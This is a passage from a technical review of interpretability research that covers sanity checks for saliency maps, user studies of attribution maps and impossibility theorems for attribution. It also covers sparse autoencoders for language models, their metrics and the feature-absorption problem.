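A sound attribution method can also produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one. MNIST images contain only a digit on a black background. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because there is nothing else to respond to. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, so their similarity would not be evidence about the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld suspected the same problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

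The task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random network would not single out. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. The last task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label.

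Guided backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks. Given the same image, its map highlighted the digit for the network that classified digits and the shape for the network that classified shapes. It marked the espresso but not the baboon for the trained network, and marked both for a random network. The theory of Nie and colleagues may explain this, since training on a new task can change which patches the filters let through.

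These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model, but they do not justify its ordinary use. Yona and Greenfeld presented example maps rather than similarity scores over a test set, and they chose tasks in which the relevant and irrelevant objects were separated. Someone who applies the method to a standard ImageNet classifier still gets a picture that would look much the same if the network had never been trained. Yona and Greenfeld concluded instead that if both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass a carefully designed test, the test may be "too weak" to help anyone choose between them.

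### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of evaluation. In an occlusion test, they replaced the 30 regions ranked highest in a map with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. On average over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on three networks. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. In the weight test, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did better than guided backpropagation and LRP.

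They blamed part of the reversal on SSIM. For patches *A* and *B* of two maps, with means *μ*, variances *σ*² and covariance *σ*_AB, it equals:

SSIM = (2*μ*_A*μ*_B + *C₁*)/(*μ*_A² + *μ*_B² + *C₁*) × (2*σ*_AB + *C₂*)/(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C₂*)

*C₁* and *C₂* are small constants. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. In the weight test a low similarity counts as good, so a program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would get an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient maps an unfair advantage. Binder and colleagues warned that tuning a method's settings to this test might select the noisier version.

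Binder and colleagues also question the order of randomization, since a cascade from the top leaves the lower layers intact until late. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Many networks also contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Randomizing that layer may therefore have little effect on the network's output, and an accurate map should then stay nearly the same. When they randomized one layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

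Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the layer above them is random. Binder and colleagues considered two groups of inputs to a unit, one at least *K* times stronger than the other, and proved that the chance of the weaker group contributing more is given by the tail of a Cauchy distribution. When the groups are the same size and *K* = 10, the chance is about 3%.

Not all of these objections apply to the original finding. Guided backpropagation still produced much the same map at the last stage of the cascade, when no trained layers were left. The occlusion test is not neutral either, since it also feeds the network altered images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that the test favoured, but their point about noise holds regardless because it follows from the formula. They accepted that a map should respond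 to the weights, but advised using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, never to rank methods.

### Attempts to repair the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix both problems. Their Smooth test randomizes the network's layers from the bottom up, and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them. Averaging removes much of the noise, and it reduced the gradient methods' lead. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

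Their Efficient test does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy *ξ*, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread out. The result is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random, where *e* is the original map and *ê* the new one:

(*ξ*(*ê*) − *ξ*(*e*))/*ξ*(*e*)

On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. But a histogram doesn't show where the scores are in the image. If randomization moved a highlight from a dog to the sofa beside it without changing its strength, the Efficient test would not detect the change.

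Hedström and colleagues also included a fake method that assigns scores at random, which should always come last. In some settings it ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, by small margins. They then scored each test from 0 to 1 on how consistently it behaved under small and large disturbances. In all 16 comparisons, at least one repaired test scored higher than the original, but often by less than the variation between runs, and no test scored above 0.74. The output of every attribution method they examined changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so by a strict yes-or-no standard all the methods passed, including guided backpropagation.

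### What a pass is worth

An attribution method must be sensitive to a network's weights in the sense that it can give different explanations for networks that decide differently. But producing similar maps for two networks is only weak evidence against a method, because the networks may rely on the same part of the image or compute nearly the same function. A sound test needs networks known to use different evidence, like the digit and shape networks of Yona and Greenfeld.

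Passing a sensitivity test proves much less than failing one. Suppose a programmer mistakenly reverses the sign of every gradient. For the seventy-year-old with asthma in the pneumonia example, the asthma score would be +2 instead of −2, so a doctor would conclude that asthma raises the predicted risk. The faulty map would still respond to every change in the weights as much as the correct one, so it would pass any test of sensitivity. Even the real gradient, which passed here, produced rankings that did worse than random ones in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues.

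Researchers in 2026 use the same logic outside image classification, as a minimum requirement rather than a ranking. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes an instrument for reading a model's neurons from their responses to a set of prompts. It requires nine checks on each combination of model and prompts. Two compare the reading with what arithmetic or random sampling alone would produce, and if either fails, researchers should not interpret the neurons. The other seven have no pass mark. They measure how much the reading depends on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and researchers report the results as limits on its use.

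*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies a similar control to AI agents that analyse data. The tester gives an agent a research question and the real data, repeats the analysis many times, and checks whether the average answer is above 50, the midpoint between no and yes. The tester also gives the agent noise in place of the data and compares the answers. An agent that always answers yes passes the first check but fails the second. The first check is still needed because an agent can answer differently on data and noise without supporting the claim under study.

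## Did attribution maps help people or answer questions about the model?

Researchers tested whether attribution maps are useful by giving people tasks and measuring whether the maps improved their performance. The maps improved performance on some tasks and made no difference or worsened it on others, and the usual scores did not predict which tasks they would help with.

### Checking whether a classifier is right

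In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to decide whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Every user saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence in it. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw attribution maps made with Grad-CAM, and a third saw maps made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations were closest to the picture's.

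The pictures came from ImageNet or from a collection of 120 dog breeds. The classifier had labelled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, and Nguyen and colleagues had slightly altered the remaining third to make the classifier mislabel them. Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have been right about 67% of the time.

| Shown with the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
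|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another, and similar training images beat Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, users shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than users shown only the classifier's confidence. These explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the classifier. On unaltered dog pictures, users shown only confidence caught 42% of its errors, while those shown Extremal Perturbation maps caught 32%. Most lay users cannot tell similar breeds apart, so a highlight on the dog's body gives them no reason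 to doubt the label.

The maps did better on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 55% was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and the best group that also saw a heatmap reached 88.8%. But all three heatmap groups beat the rule by 6 to 8 percentage points, including the group whose heatmap did not use the classifier. Much of the benefit may have come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from information about the classifier's reasons.

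Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps with better scores led to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with users' accuracy was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 and 0.22 for two measures of overlap with human-drawn boxes. In the other cases, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. These figures probably understate the relationship, because only about two people judged each picture with each map, and random variation in their answers pulls the correlations towards zero. Still, they offer little support for using such scores in place of a test with people.

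A smaller experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar images. Neither experiment covered gradients, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because Nguyen and colleagues dropped these methods after a pilot study in which the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

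A person can judge a label correctly by recognising the animal, without understanding the classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a test closer to the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues proposed. They recruited 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, a worker studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some workers saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so the maps could help only if workers learned a rule from them that applied to new images.

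In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people could not separate by leaf shape. The third used ImageNet pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, and half of the labels participants saw were wrong. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had studied without maps, and combined the three rounds into a utility score. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

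| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image in turn) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

\* Significantly better than no map

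The maps helped a lot on the first task. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the labels, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The map that ignored the network did not help, so the information about the network mattered on this task. The gains were smaller on leaves, and no method helped on foxes. The ranking of the methods also changed between tasks. Grad-CAM was the best of the six on wolves and the worst on foxes, while the plain gradient was among the worst on wolves and among the best on leaves.

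Colin and colleagues compared these results with the deletion test, which removes the pixels a map scores highest and measures how fast the prediction falls. Methods with better deletion scores were not generally more useful, and on the two tasks where maps helped, some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Six methods and three tasks are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a good deletion score does not guarantee a useful map.

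Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because a map shows where the network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still does not know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the location is enough to identify the evidence. They also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this idea. The three tasks differed in many other ways, however, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods on heart recordings, describes the same difficulty. A highlight on the T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat, could refer to its height, its shape or the interval that ends with it.

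### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The snow in the wolf example is easy to notice, and many people have heard of it, but a developer who inspects a medical model usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues created such faults on purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate age group. They did the same with a striped pattern and with a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images produced the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

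When an X-ray had a tag and the network relied on it, the maps usually highlighted the tag. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 for the gradient to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But the maps of normal networks scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background even when the tester knew about it.

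A developer who doesn't know about the tag might examine only X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps did not clearly reveal the fault. Even a perfect map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, so this result is not entirely due to flaws in the methods.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible false cues, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty model. With a warning, the faulty model's median rating was still 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps. It fell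 to 2 only among those who used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution maps to confirm a suspicion that the model relies on a visible cue. They advise computing the maps on images that contain the cue, for the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

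Such experiments are hard to interpret if a network can use either the false cue or the real object. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed this ambiguity. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random and altered only the images with one label, for example by adding a watermark. The birds no longer carried any information about the labels, so a network with more than 95% accuracy had to be using the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore have fallen on the region the alterations affected, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but a map of random scores would have reached about 40%, because the region covered that much of the image on average.

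### Opposite behaviour with the same score

People often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the input would increase the output, and a zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a preprint that the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that for many methods neither reading is safe. Two functions of a single input *x* show the problem:

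*f₁(x)* = *x*
*f₂(x)* = 2*x* up to *x* = 0.75, and 3 − 2*x* after that

Both functions equal 0 at the reference input 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. Completeness assigns a function's only input the whole change in output from the reference, so *x* scores 1 in both cases. Integrated Gradients gets this score for *f₂* by averaging a slope of 2 over the first three quarters of the path and a slope of −2 over the last quarter. But if *x* rises from 1 to 1.1, *f₁* rises to 1.1 while *f₂* falls to 0.8. If *x* is an applicant's credit score and the output is the chance of getting a loan, the applicant should try to raise *x* slightly under *f₁* but lower it slightly under *f₂*, even though the attribution is the same.

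A score of zero can mislead in the same way. A function that equals *x* up to 0.5 and 1 − *x* after that returns to 0 at *x* = 1, so its input scores 0 there, even though a small change to the input would change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a general result by treating the user as someone who carries out a statistical test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one input varies within a distance *δ* of its current value. For instance, the first hypothesis might be that the output rises and the second that it falls. The user sees only the attribution *φ* and rejects the first hypothesis with probability *h(φ)*. The test's quality depends on two numbers, each for the least favourable model:

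specificity = lowest value of 1 − *h(φ)* among models that fit the first hypothesis
sensitivity = lowest value of *h(φ)* among models that fit the second hypothesis

A perfect test would score 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores ½ on both, which adds up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no test based on a complete and linear attribution method can do better than this:

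specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The two functions show why. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "falling" with probability *p*. The answer is correct with probability 1 − *p* for *f₁* and *p* for *f₂*, and these always add up to 1. The proof extends this to any pair of behaviours by leaving each function unchanged near the current input and changing its shape somewhere between there and the reference, until both functions have the same total change and therefore the same score.

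This argument assumes that the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, so that the function can bend there. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes these bent functions, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. This lets the proof treat one input at a time. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to both.

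The plain gradient is not complete, and the theorem does not apply to it. At *x* = 1 it is 1 for *f₁* and −2 for *f₂*, so it distinguishes the two functions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can always be used to answer questions about sensitivity if the changes are small enough. Even for the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used against it, the gradient gives the right answer to a user who wants to know what a small further change to the input would do. That function rises to 1 and then stays flat, and on the flat part the gradient is 0 while Integrated Gradients gives 1.

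### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent. It does not show that Integrated Gradients or SHAP gives the wrong answer for a typical trained network, and training may favour functions without such bends. Linear models have no bends, and every common method describes them correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For functions of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve, they proved that under mild conditions on the reference, the sign of a complete score disagrees with the slope at *x* = 1 for between a quarter and a half of the functions. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show which way an input should change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close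 to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a map.

Their alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a watermark, a tester can randomly change the watermark's pixels many times, run the model each time and check whether the output changes. A model that ignores those pixels will never fail this test. Catching a model that does use them requires enough runs and a limit on how abruptly the output can change. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of models whose output changes by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number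 of inputs, so this method works only for someone who already has a specific question, and it would not have helped the developer who had never heard of the hospital tag.

### When attributions are reliable

Later work has examined when an attribution is informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows what kind of model is in use and has seen one prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs. If the model is a straight line, the gradient and one prediction determine it. But if the line may have tiny wiggles, too small to noticeably change any prediction, the gradient at one point can take any value and gives no information about predictions elsewhere.

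Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the functions' steepness is limited, but become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a maximum depth. An uninformative explanation rules nothing out for certain, though it might still make some predictions more likely than others, and even an informative one may rule out very little, perhaps only in a tiny region around the input. The practical advice is to accompany an attribution with evidence that the model, or the attribution itself, is stable near that input.

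Scientists also use SHAP to decide which inputs a model can do without, dropping those whose SHAP values have a small average size over a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model for which this method fails. The model's output clearly depends on one input, yet that input's SHAP value is exactly zero at every data point. This is possible because SHAP mixes values from different data points and runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, where the model's outputs can cancel the input's effect.

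The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a small average then means that dropping the input has little effect. Their guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the most common way of estimating SHAP values, even when its estimates are inaccurate. A large average does not prove that an input is necessary, because another column might contain the same information.

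Correlated inputs cause a different problem when someone wants to rank them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same when the model is retrained and put every pair of correlated inputs in order. For example, a lender's data may contain income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly related. Two equally accurate models can rely on them in opposite orders, so any fixed ranking contradicts one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to under 1%, at the price of reporting some inputs as tied. (They also misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both.)

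The maps of neural networks vary in a similar way. In *Signal or noise?*, the maps of networks that differed only in their random starting point had an average correlation of 0.52. The networks may use different parts of the recording, so this variation is not necessarily an error, but it means that a researcher cannot take one network's map as a discovery about the heart.

Even a stable and accurate score can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world from a model. Suppose one measurement in a blood test is the sum of a disease marker and the machine's error, and a second measurement records only the error. The best model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement has no statistical link to the disease, but the model uses it to remove the error, so the gradient for that input is −1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and reports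 that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to them. These scores describe the model correctly, but a doctor who used them to identify signs of the disease would wrongly include the second measurement.

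## How did finding a model's concepts become a trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity?

Attribution scores for language models have the same limitation as the maps that failed to help people with the fox pictures. A high score for the word "bank" doesn't show whether the model represented the word as meaning a lender or the side of a river. Researchers who wanted to know which concepts a model uses had to look at its activations instead of its inputs.

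### Why researchers could not simply read the neurons

Each number in an activation is the output of one neuron. If every neuron stood for one concept, the obvious way to find a model's concepts would be to label the neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that some neurons in image models do stand for one concept, such as those that detect curves, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

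Elhage and colleagues explained this with the superposition hypothesis, under which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference.

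They demonstrated the effect by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

If one feature of the pentagon is active with strength 1, the activation measures 1 along that feature's direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, their sum points along the direction of the inactive feature between them. It measures 0.62 along that direction and only 0.19 along each of the active ones, so the threshold picks out only the inactive feature. A network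 can tolerate such mistakes if its features are rarely active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature. They used a working definition, a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. Researchers looking for features therefore had no list of correct ones to check against, just as those working on attribution had no list of correct attributions.

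### The sparse autoencoder

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a researcher can recover a model's features by finding their directions and working out which few of them add up to each activation. Researchers can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from a shorter one if almost all the numbers in the long list are zero, but generally not otherwise.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries are the latents. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

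*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀*x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)
*x̂* = *W*_dec*z* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction *x̂* is a fixed starting point plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Researchers hope each direction matches one of the model's features.

Accurate reconstruction alone would not achieve this. With two latents per neuron, one could copy the neuron's value when it is positive and the other when it is negative. The copy would be perfect, but the latents would be no easier to understand than the neurons. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

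‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers penalise the sum of the latents as a substitute for the number of active latents, which is what they want to keep small. That number stays the same when the weights change slightly, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. Using the sum has side effects. For example, halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues, whose 2023 work set the pattern for later autoencoders, prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

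The penalty also makes active latents too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 and a latent has the correct direction. If the latent's value is *z*, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent takes the value 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too weak.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Three numbers came to describe how well a sparse autoencoder works:

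L0 = average number of active latents
explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *μ*‖²)
loss recovered = 1 − (*E*(*x̂*) − *E*(*x*)) / (*E*(0) − *E*(*x*))

L0 measures sparsity, and the other two measure the quality of the reconstruction. In the formula for explained variance, *μ* is the average activation, so an autoencoder that always output *μ* would score 0%. Loss recovered depends on how well the language model still predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *E*(*x*) is the model's usual prediction error, *E*(*x̂*) is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and *E*(0) is its error when zeros do. Researchers use this score because an autoencoder could capture most of the variance and still lose a small part that the model's predictions depend on.

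The score can be misleading because it uses zeros as the point of comparison. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, reports errors for Gemma-7B, a Google language model whose usual error is 2.54. Setting the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, to zero at layer 20 raises the error to 19.59. Setting the output of that layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, to zero raises it only to 2.57. A reconstruction that raised the error from 2.54 to 2.57 would therefore score 99.8% on the residual stream and 0% on the attention output. This does not affect comparisons between autoencoders trained on the same part of a model.

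An autoencoder can also score well while making the model's predictions much worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### From small models to GPT-4

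In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and found many latents that people could interpret. In 2024, researchers applied the method to commercial models. Templeton et al. trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but according to Gao et al., only 12 million were still in use. The rest were dead, meaning they had not been active once in 10 million tokens. Gao et al.'s largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. In some of their tests without precautions against this, up to 90% of latents were dead.

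Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they used more computing power, much as the error of language models does. But they pointed out that, unlike a language model's predictions, an autoencoder's reconstructions are of no use to the people who train it, who want its latents. A larger autoencoder can reconstruct activations more easily, so its lower error does not show that its latents are better.

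Increasing sparsity makes reconstruction worse, so researchers compared types of autoencoder by training several of each with different values of λ and plotting reconstruction quality against L0. A type whose curve lay above another's everywhere was better on both measures, which researchers call a Pareto improvement. Most new designs in 2024 changed how an autoencoder decides which latents are active. To see how they differ, suppose an autoencoder has four latents, and before any selection the encoder gives them the values 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for one word, and 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for another.

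| Type | Which latents stay active | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All above zero | 2.0, 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, with *k* = 2 | The two highest for each word | 2.0, 1.1 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| BatchTopK, with an average of 2 | The four highest across both words | 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5 | All above their own threshold | 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 |

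Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced Gated autoencoders, which calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first calculation, which prevents shrinkage. At many of the places they tested, a Gated autoencoder needed half as many active latents as the standard type to recover the same share of the loss. They gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents so that both types used the same computing power.

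TopK, from Gao and colleagues, needs no penalty because it keeps a fixed number of latents active. It performed better than ReLU autoencoders and about as well as Gated ones. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) then introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and directly penalises the number of active latents. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a single activation, but it changes the average loss over many activations. The researchers estimated that change from latents whose values lie close to their thresholds. At the same L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than Gated autoencoders.

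At the end of 2024, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed only the average number of active latents per token, so the number could vary from one token to the next. Their autoencoders beat TopK on two language models and were comparable to JumpReLU.

By 2024, the trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction was the standard measure of progress. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large collection of autoencoders for one of Meta's models, calls this trade-off a "canonical" metric. *Aligned Training* (2026) still reports Pareto improvements on it, across two language models, three autoencoder sizes and four sparsity levels.

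### What the developers thought of their own scores

The researchers who built these autoencoders knew that their metrics were proxies. In the Gated autoencoder paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that an autoencoder could "score well on these metrics and still fail to be useful" for interpretability. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team referred to "cheap metrics like L0 and loss recovered". The JumpReLU paper acknowledged that nobody knew how well even interpretability ratings predicted practical usefulness.

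Gao and colleagues wrote that the goal was to find useful features, "not to improve the sparsity-reconstruction frontier". An autoencoder with unlimited latents could get the best possible score, perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, by acting as a lookup table with one latent for every possible activation. The researchers therefore also used other tests, such as whether any single latent could separate the classes in each of 61 labelled datasets. Larger autoencoders generally did better on these tests, but the best L0 depended on the test. Raising L0 made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of words, but it improved results on the labelled datasets until L0 became very high.

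Several teams also asked people to judge the latents. In one study, raters scored Gated and standard latents 0, 1 or 2 for whether they could interpret them. The raters were authors or their colleagues, and they did not know which type they were looking at. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a margin of error that reached down to zero. In the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 latents and found the three types about equally interpretable. Automated scores, in which a language model judges the latents, differed only slightly. These studies were meant to check that better reconstruction did not make the latents harder to interpret, and they found that it did not. They also show that the curve could improve a great deal while people found the latents only about as easy to interpret as before.

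There was even some evidence that training with a low L0 produced worse directions. Google DeepMind's team kept the decoders of trained autoencoders and replaced the encoders with a slower but more powerful search for the best combination of directions. Decoders trained with a high L0 gave better results than those trained with a low L0, even when the search could use only a few directions at a time. In the paper on Gated autoencoders, for example, standard decoders trained with an L0 of about 100 beat those trained with an L0 of about 10 at almost every level of sparsity.

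### How a wrong answer can get a better score

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that training can reward latents that misrepresent the model's features when one feature always implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it always starts with S.

Suppose that 30% of the words in a text start with S and that a third of these are the word "short". The model has a direction *s* for "starts with S" and a direction *t* for "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Leaving other features aside, the activation for "short" is *s* + *t*, and the activation for any other S-word is *s*. An autoencoder can represent this in two ways:

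| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S latent | *s* | *s* |
| Direction of the "short" latent | *t* | *s* + *t* |
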